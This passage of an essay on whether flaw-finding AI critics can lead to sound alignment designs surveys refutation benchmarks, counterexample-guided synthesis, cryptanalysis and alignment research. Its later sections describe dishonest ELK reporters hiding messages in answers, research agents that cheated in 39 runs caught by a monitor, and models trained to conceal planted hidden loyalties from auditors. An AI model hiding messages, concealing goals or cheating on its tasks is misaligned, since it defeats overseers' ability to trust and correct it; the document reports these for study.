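The small model Qwen3-4B refuted 30%, as did the best of five models that were nearly twice its size and specialised in mathematics. Their extra mathematical training apparently didn't help them refute. Zouak and colleagues then trained Qwen3-4B with rewards from the Python checker for about nine hours on one consumer graphics card. After this training it refuted 50%, in the same range as the commercial models.

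This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who wants a weak but useful critic. However, every false statement in the study was made by removing a condition, so a model could learn to look for what was missing. An alignment scheme might be flawed without missing a condition, and the breaker wouldn't know in advance that it was flawed.

Zouak and colleagues also tested whether the models recognised true statements. Before any training, Qwen3-4B recognised 27% of 347 true theorems when asked in the same way as for the counterexamples. After they first trained it to imitate examples of counterexamples, it refuted slightly more false statements, 35% instead of 30%, but it recognised none of the true theorems and confidently made up counterexamples to them. It had seen only false statements in training and had learned what a counterexample looks like without learning to check that the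 conclusion really fails.

Training with rewards repaired this, but how well depended on the reward. One model was rewarded whenever the conclusion failed in its example, even if the example broke the statement's other conditions. It recognised about 65% of the true theorems. Another was also given partial rewards for meeting those conditions and for using the right format, and it recognised 34%. Both refuted 50% of the false statements, so breakers that are equally good at refuting false claims can differ widely in how often they recognise that there is nothing to refute. A breaker that objects to everything would never approve a flawed scheme, but people would have to check its false objection to every sound one.

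### Conjectures that mathematicians had not settled

In 2026 the strongest models began refuting claims that experts had believed for decades. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured an upper limit. On 20 May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with arrangements that exceed the limit, built using algebraic number theory, a field developed for different purposes. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) reports that nine mathematicians published a check of the argument the same day, and that the model wasn't designed specifically for mathematics.

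Inspired by this result, four mathematicians disproved the sum-product conjecture for real numbers, which says roughly that a finite set of numbers can't have both few different sums and few different products. According to *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro* (2026), a model publicly released before the mathematicians' proof could have found a disproof without help.

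*GPT, the Counterexample Machine* (Sra, 2026) collects more than 15 counterexamples that Sra found with GPT Pro models over a year. Some are very easy to check. One answers a 2009 question about whether an inequality holds for a certain family of polynomials. In GPT-5 Pro's example, the inequality would require 7,125 to be no greater than 6,405.

Not every claimed disproof was valid. Sra mentions an attempted disproof of the Connes rigidity conjecture, which concerns a certain class of groups. The AI reportedly used a group outside that class. An objection to an alignment scheme could be invalid for the same reason if it describes a failure outside the scheme's stated scope.

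A contributor to *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) found it easier to imagine a model that lacked some essential mathematical abilities finding a counterexample than finding a proof. This is close to the hope behind the critic proposal. But the contributor added that, with a major problem just solved, even a modest conclusion about what models lack would be hard to demonstrate and might not be true.

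The unit distance result doesn't fit well with the idea that a model can only find flaws. To refute Erdős's conjecture, the model had to construct something mathematicians had failed to find for eighty years, which took as much creativity as many proofs do. Models of this kind also prove theorems. Sra mentions a document with ten results from an OpenAI model, several with computer-checkable proofs. These reports leave out failed attempts, so we can't judge from them whether the models are better at refuting or proving. They contain no example of a model that can do research-level refutation but not research-level proof.

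### Checking an answer and finding a failure

Many researchers hold that evaluation is easier than generation for language models too, and they call the difference the generation-verification gap. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a common explanation. Producing a solution requires a model to discover a whole chain of steps that fit together, while checking one only requires it to see whether each step follows.

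REFUTE seems to contradict this, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that verification can sometimes be harder than solving. But a contest program doesn't come with a chain of reasoning to check. Every line of the coin program does what it should. The mistake is an unstated assumption about which coins it will be given, and a breaker has to search for coins that violate it. Checking such a counterexample is easy, but finding one is a kind of generation. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) attributes the gap to the amount of search required, and by that account a breaker can lose much of the advantage people expect a checker to have.

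The gap is clearer for simple facts. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight models invented facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. The models learned to say whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure. Further training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to name it more than their ability to recognise it.

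Davidson and colleagues then changed some of the facts and trained the models on the new versions. When asked a question, the models gave the new answer, but when asked whether an answer was correct, they accepted both the new one and the old one. This time, the models were worse at judging answers than at producing them. But recognising a fact takes no search, so these results are weak evidence of how well a model could find a flaw in a program or an alignment scheme.

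### From exact problems to alignment schemes

The studies suggest that solving and refuting are related but separable skills. In CodeHacker, models that were better at solving problems were usually better at refuting wrong answers, and in REFUTE, models sometimes failed to refute a wrong answer because they couldn't solve the problem. But GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-3.0-Flash matched each other in one skill and differed in the other. Nine hours of training also made a small model about as good at refuting wrong answers as much larger commercial models.

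Refuting wrong answers sometimes looks harder than solving problems, which counts against the idea that a good critic can be a poor designer. Part of the difference may come from training, since developers have trained models far more to solve problems than to refute wrong answers. More practice at refuting might narrow the gap. Still, the models that score best here find some flaws, but none is close to finding one in every flawed answer.

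Contest programs are weak evidence about alignment schemes because contest problems have exact specifications. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers that are accurate, easy to run and hard to fool exist only in areas such as formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. REFUTE left out 152 problems because comparing two outputs wasn't enough to tell right from wrong, and the same standard would exclude nearly every alignment scheme.

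A breaker can also run a contest program before proposing a counterexample. But the AI that an alignment scheme would produce may not exist yet, so the breaker has to predict what training will produce and how the result will behave. This makes flaws in alignment schemes harder to find than the contest results suggest. On the other hand, REFUTE's programs were nearly correct, and many alignment schemes may have flaws that are much easier to find. The comparison with solving also fails, because every problem in REFUTE came with an official solution, whereas nobody has a sound scheme for aligning a powerful AI to compare a model's designs with.

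## How counterexamples can and cannot lead to a sound design

A breaker that has never designed anything could still help people find a sound scheme. They propose a scheme, the breaker gives a counterexample, and they rule out every other scheme they know of that fails in the same case. They then propose one of the remaining schemes and repeat this until the breaker finds no counterexample. Both the breaker and the source of the proposals affect whether the process ends in a sound scheme and how soon.

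### The loop that fills in programs

Computer scientists use this loop, called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, to write programs automatically. Lecture slides from the University of Washington trace it to a 2006 conference paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and colleagues. As Solar-Lezama explains in *The Sketching Approach to Program Synthesis*, the programmer writes part of a program and leaves holes for the computer to fill.

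His smallest example is a program that should double a number x. The programmer has written "multiply x by a constant" but hasn't chosen the constant. The loop might find the constant like this.

1. The computer picks a random input, say x = 0, and looks for a constant that works on it. Every constant does, because zero times anything is zero, so it might propose 5.
2. A second program, the validator, searches for an input on which multiplying by 5 doesn't double the number. It returns x = 1, which gives 5 instead of 2.
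3. The computer drops every constant that fails on x = 1. Only 2 remains.
4. The validator finds no input on which 2 fails, and the loop stops.

The one counterexample ruled out 3, 17 and a million as well as 5. Solar-Lezama's main observation is that a few well-chosen inputs are often enough, because any candidate that handles them handles all the others.

The method also works on harder programs. One of his examples is a barrier, code that makes several parallel processes wait for each other. The programmer listed the four things the barrier had to do but not their order or conditions, and a laptop found a working version in less than three minutes. It proved that version correct only for three processes that each reach the barrier three times. The validator could therefore find any flaw within those limits, but its approval didn't show that the barrier would work for four processes.

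When a parallel program fails, the validator returns the order of events that led to the failure, and the computer has to work out which other candidates would fail the same way. For alignment schemes, this step takes judgement. In the backup example, the raters preferred a false report because a half-finished file looked complete in the list. If the engineers conclude that raters should open the files, they rule out only the schemes in which nobody opens them. If they instead conclude that raters reward whatever looks true, they rule out many more, including schemes with twice as many raters or better-paid ones. How much the oracle's counterexample rules out therefore depends on what the engineers understand.

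The programmer also decides which candidates the loop can try. Solar-Lezama notes that programmers easily leave out an option that turns out to be necessary. The validator will then correctly refute every candidate, and no number of counterexamples will add the missing option.

### From a complete breaker to a designer

A complete breaker, which finds a flaw whenever there is one, can be used to find a sound scheme if it has enough time and a source of proposals that eventually includes one.

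To see why, call the proposals s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, and let sₖ be the first sound one. People give them to the breaker in order and stop at the first one it doesn't refute. That one is sₖ, because the breaker finds a flaw in every earlier proposal and sₖ has no flaw to find.

This argument requires no knowledge of design. The candidate schemes could come from a program that prints every possible text in order of length, since any sound scheme that fits in a finite text would eventually appear. But with an alphabet of 30 characters, there are about 10⁴⁴³¹ texts that are 3,000 characters long, and the program would never get through them. So the argument doesn't show that a complete breaker could be used as a designer in practice.

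Every proposal must also make the claim that people actually want. Otherwise the loop might stop at a scheme whose only claim is trivially true and guarantees nothing useful. No breaker can be complete for every possible scheme, so the source must propose only schemes from a family for which this breaker is complete, and that family must contain a sound scheme.

In *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning*, Jha and Seshia (2015) call a question to a complete breaker a "correctness query" and a question to an incomplete one a "counterexample query". They add that the loop must end if there are finitely many candidates and each round rules out at least one, but may go on forever if there are infinitely many.

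Finding and fixing counterexamples can go on forever if the builder only patches individual cases. Suppose a builder is asked for a program that doubles numbers and responds to each counterexample by adding a line to a table: 1 becomes 2, then 2 becomes 4, then 3 becomes 6. Every table fails on some number that isn't in it yet. The program "multiply by 2" would end the loop, but this builder never proposes it. Even a complete breaker, which finds a flaw whenever one exists, can't lead this builder to a correct program.

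### Twenty rounds or a million

In *Queries and Concept Learning* (1988), Dana Angluin worked out how many proposals such a loop can take. A learner has to identify an unknown rule and receives a counterexample after each wrong guess. One of her examples is the rule for which poker hands beat which. Suppose the learner guesses that a hand wins if it contains two or three cards of equal value. One counterexample is a pair of twos, which loses to a pair of jacks. Another is a hand with no pair that wins because its highest card is a queen and the other hand's is a jack. Both are correct, but they lead the learner to different next guesses, because the first shows that some pairs beat others and the second shows that a hand can win without a pair.

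Suppose there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) candidate schemes and exactly one is sound. If each counterexample rules out half of the remaining schemes, only the sound one is left after 20 rounds, which take 20 days at one round a day. If each counterexample rules out only the scheme that people have just proposed, they may need 1,048,575 rounds, which would take about 2,900 years at the same rate.

Angluin's worst case resembles a lock with 20 switches and a single setting that opens it. The learner proposes a setting, and the breaker truthfully answers that it doesn't open the lock, which rules out only that setting.

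The learner can halve the number of candidates each time by using a majority vote. For every possible case, it works out what most of the remaining candidates would do and proposes a rule that does the same. If that rule fails in some case, at least half of the candidates fail in it too, so the learner can drop them all.

However, the rule formed by majority vote may not be one of the candidates. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with rankings. Suppose the remaining candidates rank three items as A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, but no single ranking can do all three. Alignment schemes could have the same problem. A builder who followed the majority of 1,000 training methods in each case might describe behaviour that no training method produces.

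The number of rounds also depends on how the breaker chooses among its objections. When the learner proposes a wrong setting for the lock, the breaker can either point out that the setting fails or name the one that works. If it chooses between these at random, the learner has an even chance of hearing the answer in each round and needs about two counterexamples on average, instead of up to a million.

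Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, proved that a learner given random counterexamples can find the right answer in any finite set of n candidates with at most log₂ n proposals on average, which is 20 for 1,048,576 candidates. The learner never has to propose anything outside the set. Braverman and colleagues proved a similar result for any breaker that would report the same counterexample if the proposal and the right answer were swapped, such as one that always reports the simplest case in which they differ. So the same complete breaker could lead people to a sound scheme in weeks or keep them searching for millennia, depending on which of its true objections it reports.

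These results assume that the learner also finds out the right answer. Braverman and colleagues considered a breaker that reports only where a proposal fails. With k possible answers to each case, the number of rounds can grow by a factor of roughly k log k. Yes-or-no questions need no extra rounds, because if "yes" is wrong the answer is "no". The backup example needs none either, because people know what the model should have reported. They could need more rounds in cases where nobody is sure how a good model would behave.

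Even the most helpful teacher may need a million examples to distinguish one model from others. Suppose one model behaves well on every input, and each of 1,048,575 others misbehaves on a single input of its own, as in the example with the factors of RSA-2048. To identify the good model from examples alone, a teacher would have to show how it behaves on all 1,048,575 triggers. Learning theorists call the number of examples that the best possible teacher needs the teaching dimension, and Jha and Seshia note that it can be as high as one less than the number of candidates. If someone happens to propose the good model, a complete breaker can confirm it without those examples, because it would have found a flaw if there were one.

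### What an incomplete breaker leaves behind

If the breaker is incomplete, the loop ends with a scheme that this particular breaker can't break. Angluin analysed a very simple breaker of this kind, which just tries random cases. It should run

qᵢ = (1/ε) (ln(1/δ) + i ln 2)

tests on the i-th proposal, rounded up. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the proposal that finally passes will fail in no more than a share ε of cases. If people want to be 95% sure of a failure rate no higher than 1%, the first proposal needs 369 tests and the tenth needs 993. The number goes up because each new proposal is another chance for a bad scheme to pass by luck.

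Running more tests reduces the role of luck, but it doesn't reveal very rare failures. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an extreme example in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. A program accepts about 10²⁴⁰⁰ inputs and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of them. Testing a billion random inputs per second would not find one of these before the end of the universe, but an intelligent adversary who understood the program might.

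Expert breakers do much better than random tests, but they also stop looking at some point. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) describes a client who wanted to design his own encryption algorithm. The client had no training in cryptography and called himself a designer, not an analyst. Schneier's company broke the algorithm in a day. The client repaired it, and they broke it in two days. He repaired it again, and they broke it again. They did not break the fourth version in the 40 hours that the contract paid for, and the client was happy.

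Schneier thought the client was in one way worse off than before. The client had started with an algorithm that any competent cryptographer could see was bad, and now had one whose flaws might take more than a few days to find, along with a written analysis to show potential buyers. He had fixed the flaws that these analysts could find in the time available, which gave him no particular reason to think there weren't others.

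Schneier does say that most good cryptographic systems became good by going through this loop. His example is IPSec, a protocol for protecting internet traffic, which a committee developed publicly while others proposed changes, attacked them and argued about the results. He adds that DES, an older encryption standard, had received hundreds of thousands of hours of analysis, thousands of times as much as his client paid for. Even so, he writes that a standard review by competent cryptographers can prove only that a system is insecure.

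The best-known lesson from such cases is Schneier's law, which the writer Cory Doctorow named in 2004. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier writes that anyone can create an algorithm they can't break themselves, but it is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of trying. The idea is much older, and Schneier quotes a similar complaint by Charles Babbage from 1864.

The law applies when the same person repeatedly builds a scheme and tries to break it. The process ends when that person runs out of objections, so the people who are worst at finding flaws finish first. An AI model that checked its own alignment schemes would have the same problem.

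### Taking an assumption out of the argument

Yudkowsky thinks that designing a secure system takes more than getting better at breaking systems. He calls the ability to imagine attacks and block them "ordinary paranoia", and thinks the deeper skill is guarding against mistakes in your own reasoning. He says a system's security rests on a story about why the system is safe, which is much the same as a safety argument. A good designer tries to make that story depend on fewer assumptions.

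His main example is a computer that checks passwords when people log in. The simplest design keeps all the passwords in a file. An attacker might read the file, so an ordinarily paranoid programmer moves it to a part of the disk that is hard to get into. The safety argument now assumes that nobody will get in, but the code that guards that part could have a bug, or there might be a way to read the disk without going through that code.

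The programmer might then encrypt the file. The computer has to decrypt it to check a password, so the key must also be somewhere on the computer, where the attacker may be able to steal it. The programmer could encrypt that key with a second hidden key, and keep adding keys until there are seven. But an attacker who can read the whole disk gets all of them at once. If there is a 10% chance of that, the chance of losing every key is at least 10%, however many there are. The chance would be one in ten million if the attacker had to find each of the seven keys separately, with an independent 10% chance of finding each one.

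Yudkowsky's preferred solution is to store only a one-way hash of each password, which is the result of a calculation that is easy to do and very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. An attacker who reads the file can't log in by typing a hash from it, because the computer would hash it again and get something else.

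The safety argument now assumes that the hash is hard to reverse and that people choose good passwords, but no longer that nobody can read the file. If someone's password is "password", an attacker can hash that word and look for the result in the file. Yudkowsky would therefore add a random value to each password before hashing it, which slows this kind of guessing. He would also still protect the file, in case the hash had a secret weakness. But hashing protects the passwords however an attacker reads the file, including in ways nobody has thought of, whereas hiding the file blocks only one of those ways.

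Yudkowsky takes the same approach to AI. He was once discussing how to track an AI system's improvement, so that it couldn't do too much thinking overnight without people involved. The other person thought it unlikely that an AI would improve that fast. Yudkowsky answered that a design shouldn't depend on this being true. The system could measure its own improvement and suspend itself after a set amount until a programmer had checked it. As long as that mechanism worked, nobody would need to guess how fast the AI might improve.

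*Security Mindset* (abramdemski, 2022), a wiki entry, argues that someone could go on finding and patching flaws forever, so a secure system needs a positive argument that it is secure, based on few assumptions, each of them very certain. The number of assumptions matters because if ten each have an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 60%, compared with about 90% for two. The entry concludes that making such arguments takes a different mindset from finding security holes.

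### Whether a breaker could question the assumptions too

In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Amber, a philanthropist, doubts that there are two mindsets. She thinks hashing the passwords is just a cleverer idea than hiding them. Coral, a security professional, replies that real-world categories are often fuzzy, but that these still seem to her to be two kinds of thinking. Neither offers much evidence. When Amber asks how to learn the deeper skill, Coral calls her own advice a wild guess.

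She advises writing out the safety argument and repeatedly replacing each assumption with plainer ones until only neutral facts remain. For example, "nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy", which means at least as many equally likely possibilities as 50 coin tosses, and "no attacker can make more than a trillion guesses". Fifty coin tosses have about 1,126 trillion possible outcomes, so an attacker who makes a trillion guesses has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of success. The limit on guesses then becomes three assumptions: the system accepts at most one guess per second on each connection, the attack lasts less than a month, and the attacker has fewer than 300,000 connections. Together, these limit the attacker to about 780 billion guesses.

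A breaker could be very useful here by pointing out that an attacker might have a million connections, which would allow about 2.6 trillion guesses in a month. At the beginning of the password example, it could have pointed out that the argument depended on nobody reading the file. Looking for a false assumption is one way of looking for a flaw, so much of the deeper skill is breaking, applied to the argument for a system as well as to the system itself. The distinction between ordinary paranoia and the deeper skill is therefore different from the distinction between breakers and builders.

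The objection "You are assuming that nobody can read this file" shows programmers which assumption to remove, but it doesn't give them the hash. They still have to know or invent a calculation that is easy in one direction and hard in the other. Today any programmer can look one up.

The engineers in the backup example have a harder problem. Their scheme assumes that raters can tell whether a report is true. For backups, they could remove this assumption by having a separate program restore each copy on a spare machine and compare it with the original. The scheme would then assume instead that the model can't tamper with the program's result. But their claim covers all of the model's duties, some of which may be too complicated for any such test. The builder in *Eliciting latent knowledge* was looking for a general way to do without the assumption about raters. A breaker can easily identify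 that assumption, but nobody knows what to replace it with.

Removing an assumption can also take less skill at attack than blocking attacks one by one. Companies used to send email from addresses at donotreply.com because they assumed replies would go nowhere. Then someone registered the domain and received the replies, including automatic ones that quoted bank statements and details of military bases in Iraq. A programmer good at imagining attacks could have foreseen this and used a different address. But a programmer who didn't want to depend on where replies went could have made sure that automatic replies didn't quote the original message, even without foreseeing the attack. If many sound designs are like this, a good designer may be only moderately good at finding flaws.

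### What cryptographers learned from breaking

Cryptographers generally expect people who design ciphers to have experience breaking them. Schneier advises asking anyone who claims to have invented a secure system what systems they have broken. A reader's comment on his post quotes Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP. As a student, Zimmermann invented a cipher he thought was brilliant, and years later he found it in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in code-breaking. He also remembered Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, saying he would never trust an algorithm whose designer hadn't first spent a lot of time cracking codes.

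Snow's rule is that designers need experience breaking systems. It doesn't follow that everyone with that experience can design them, just as surgeons must know anatomy but not every anatomist can perform surgery. The worry about a breaker-only oracle is that skill at breaking would bring skill at design. To support that worry, we need cases in which breaking a system led to a new design.

One such case is SIDH, a method published in 2011 for two people to agree on a secret key while others listen. It uses elliptic curves, whose points can be added together, and isogenies, which are maps between these curves that respect the addition. Both people start from the same public curve. Each chooses a secret isogeny and publishes the curve it leads to. Each also publishes where their isogeny sends certain points, called torsion points, so that the two can combine their isogenies and get the same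 key. An eavesdropper who could work out either isogeny from this information would have the key.

SIKE, a version of SIDH, was a candidate in the US government's search for encryption that quantum computers can't break, and it advanced to the fourth round on 5 July 2022. Less than four weeks later, Castryck and Decru (2022) posted *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH*. Their program broke SIKE's lowest security level in about ten minutes on one processor core. *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022) reported times of about 2, 8 and 20 hours for three higher settings. A 2023 talk by Castryck and Decru, also called *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, lists attacks from the previous eleven years that worked against unusual parameters or reused keys.

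In 2023, soon after the attack on SIDH appeared, Basso, Maino and Pope proposed FESTA, an encryption method that uses the attack to decrypt messages. Only the recipient has the secret that turns an incoming message into a problem the attack can solve. In *QFESTA*, Nakagawa and Onuki then developed a variant with more practical parameters. Onuki had explained the attack in a talk within a week of its appearance.

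Petit's older family of attacks on SIDH had already become the basis of an encryption method called *Séta*. Encrypting with Séta reveals the images of torsion points, which is the kind of information Castryck and Decru's attack relies on. A design based on one attack may therefore be vulnerable to a later one, and this could also happen to FESTA.

SIDH also gives Yudkowsky's argument some support. Onuki's talk (小貫, 2022), *SIDHへの鍵復元攻撃について*, separates two problems. In the first, an attacker knows only the two curves and has to find an isogeny between them. In the second, the attacker also knows where the isogeny sends some extra points. Castryck and Decru's attack solves only the second. The safety argument for SIDH relied on the assumption that publishing those points would do no harm. A designer who wanted fewer assumptions would have tried to do without the points, but the two users need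 them to arrive at the same key, so removing the assumption would have required a new method.

Breaking SIDH helped cryptographers design FESTA because they had a published explanation of why the attack works, which drew on a theorem about products of elliptic curves. A breaker that reported only the recovered secret keys would have shown just as clearly that SIDH was insecure, but it would have given FESTA's designers very little to work with.

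## What alignment research shows about finding and fixing failures

In cryptography, attacks have sometimes led to new designs. In alignment research, the clearest case of the same people designing and attacking schemes is the work on the diamond vault by Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They repeatedly proposed ways to train a reporter that honestly describes what has happened in the vault, then looked for a way each could fail. *ARC's first technical report*, which announced the work, describes its main contribution as a set of possible approaches and a more precise account of why the problem seems hard, and does not claim a solution.

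### A contest with 197 proposals

Early in 2022, the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to propose training methods for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). *Prizes for ELK proposals* explains that for every method the center's researchers had thought of, they could describe a case in which the model gives clearly wrong answers to simple questions despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. The center offered $5,000 for any proposal that could handle all the counterexamples published so far. The top prize of $50,000 was for a proposal that was new to the researchers and either looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. Entrants could therefore win a prize with an unsound scheme if breaking it required a new counterexample.

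The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the center received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. Nobody won $50,000, and the results include a counterexample to every main family of proposals.

The camera footage can be identical whether the diamond is safe or a thief has taken it and faked the picture. Only an honest reporter would answer differently in the two cases, so some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. The center's counterexample was a dishonest reporter that uses the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick among answers a human would find plausible, which makes its answers more varied but no more honest.

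Random answers aren't useful, so other entrants proposed rewarding the reporter only if its answers help a second AI with some task, such as guessing the first AI's internal state. A dishonest reporter could then pass information to the second AI through its choice of words, as two card players might agree that "nice weather" means an ace. Entrants tried to block this by limiting the possible answers and checking that they were consistent with each other. The center's next counterexample was a reporter that hides its message in answers about things the footage doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. People could avoid asking about the moon, but if someone may have tampered with the cameras, the footage also leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether anyone did.

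Sixteen people or teams won prizes with versions of this idea because breaking it required a substantial new assumption about how well a reporter could hide messages.

Nobody could test these counterexamples the way the engineers tested the one about the backup, because each describes how a future model might work. People have to judge whether a model could work that way. For example, two of the winning entries proposed compressing the AI's state into a summary that is good enough for answering questions but not for working out what a human would believe. The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a summary built from a prediction of the human's beliefs, though the center grants that it isn't clear a computer could feasibly produce one.

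Most of the proposals explored approaches that the center had already considered, and its researchers were surprised by how similar many of them were. Many also failed for the same reasons. For example, two separate families of proposals fail if the reporter scrambles its own workings so that nobody can adapt it to another task. About a dozen counterexamples were enough to defeat the main families, so someone looking for flaws in such a contest could defeat many proposals by learning those counterexamples and recognising where each applies.

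### Breaking every proposal without having a sound one

The center's researchers understood this problem about as well as anyone, and they could find a flaw in every proposal but couldn't design a sound one. This is some evidence that skill at finding flaws doesn't guarantee skill at design.

However, there may be no scheme that meets the researchers' standard. For example, there is no largest prime number, but anyone can learn to refute a claim to have found it. Multiplying all the primes up to the claimed prime and adding one gives a number that must have a prime factor larger than the claimed prime. If the vault problem is similar, the researchers' failure to solve it isn't evidence of how good they are at design.

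The contest also made breaking unusually easy, because a breaker did not have to show that a failure was likely. The Alignment Research Center lists nine unfavourable features of the world that a proposal should handle all at once, unless its author can show that some are impossible. One is that after tampering, no further action would ever reveal that anything was wrong. An objection to this approach is that a builder who has to plan for every speculative danger ends up searching a tiny and contorted part of the possible designs.

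We also don't know how these researchers would respond to a sound scheme because, as far as anyone knows, they never received one. They might recognise it, or they might find another pessimistic assumption under which it fails.

Even an oracle as good at breaking schemes as these researchers could leave people with only what the center had in 2022, a long list of proposals and a reason why each one fails. Some later work aims for less than a full solution. According to *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025*, Yoshua Bengio's proposed system doesn't fully solve the problem, but people could trust it not to lie when it expresses high confidence.

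### Agents that repair measured failures

AI agents can already do much of the work of repairing alignment failures that people can measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 retrain small open models to reduce one of ten failures. The ten were sycophancy (giving in to a user's stated belief instead of sticking to the truth), deception, power seeking, reward hacking, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, concealing uncertainty, complying with disguised harmful requests, and obeying instructions hidden in data.

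For each failure, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results on a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it. After another copy of Claude approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The rules prohibited training on benchmark questions or copying a stronger model's behaviour.

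A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, it calculated how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the method had closed:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improved from 0.6 to 0.8 had closed half the gap. The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these fractions across benchmarks, so a method that closed none of the gap on one benchmark scored zero, however well it did on the others. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

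The agents' best scores rose steadily for all ten failures. For each failure, the leading method also beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark that the agents did not know about. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also tested the best methods with Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, simulates the software in them and tries to draw out bad behaviour over several turns. The retrained models did better than the originals on almost every failure. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve on, the results didn't generalise. The agents needed several different measurements of a failure to produce a repair that worked beyond those measurements.

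### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. The researchers averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues implemented and scored. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the seven, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities.

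Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the top score would be about five points too high on average. This bias doesn't explain the gains on the extra benchmark, because scores on that benchmark didn't affect which method led the leaderboard.

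In another experiment, 30 runs each started from one of the human ideas, while in 30 others the agents chose their own direction. Both groups reached similar scores, which suggests that the agents didn't need an experienced researcher to tell them where to start. It doesn't show that they could do without human research, because they had all read the published literature first and relied on it heavily. For instance, 98% of their methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on earlier published work.

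In another experiment, closer to what an AI company might want to do, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. In about 60 hours, it tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, brought the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released Claude Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full alignment training. However, both scores come from Petri audits, which Sonnet 5 also used to guide its search. In the main experiments, Petri was a separate test that nobody had used to choose the methods.

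### Known failures and unknown ones

The agents repaired failures that Chen and colleagues had already defined and measured. They knew which benchmarks the target model had to improve on and how badly it did on each. They never had to notice a failure that nobody had described, or argue that a model would behave well in cases the benchmarks didn't cover. The study is therefore evidence that AI can repair known failures, but not that it can discover unknown ones or design a sound alignment scheme.

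The repairs were also partial. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the setup to see which mattered, and in these single runs on sycophancy the agents closed between 17% and 29% of the gap. These improvements are useful but fall far short of a sound scheme.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve on when a failure has no benchmark. They suggest, among other things, training a model on the failures of earlier generations of AI models to predict new ones. Such a model would be a breaker, and it would have to do the work that people did in this study.

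The agents sometimes cheated. In 39 of 1,601 runs (2.4%), an automated monitor flagged cheating and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed it. None of the 39 resulting methods was the best that Chen and colleagues reported for a failure, and only one reached the top three on its leaderboard. The true rate could be higher, because the count includes only cheating that the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues add that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

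### Agents that audit models for hidden flaws

Other AI agents examine finished models for bad behaviour, a job closer to a breaker's. *ANCHOR* (2026) reports that Marks and colleagues built agents that look for problems such as deception and hidden goals, and used them to test Claude Opus 4 before its release. Petri also helps researchers find bad behaviour, but they have to specify which kind to test for. For example, it can discover a new situation in which a model deceives its user, but only if someone has thought to look for deception.

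In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could uncover behaviours that a model was hiding. They trained 56 language models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, and not to confess when asked directly. An investigator agent used various tools to look for the behaviour. The most effective tools had other models write many different prompts for the target model. Models that had learned the behaviour from synthetic documents were easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. Better training against confessing also made auditing harder.

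This is closer to discovery than anything the agents in Chen and colleagues' study did. But Sheshadri and colleagues had to think of all 14 behaviours to plant them, so finding them is weaker evidence that an investigator could find behaviours nobody has imagined. The investigator could also question a finished model, which a breaker examining an alignment scheme may not be able to do.

*Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports an experiment showing that giving some Petri auditors extra material, such as transcripts of the target model on a related benchmark, can also change their results. If an audit finds nothing, a better-informed auditor might still find something.

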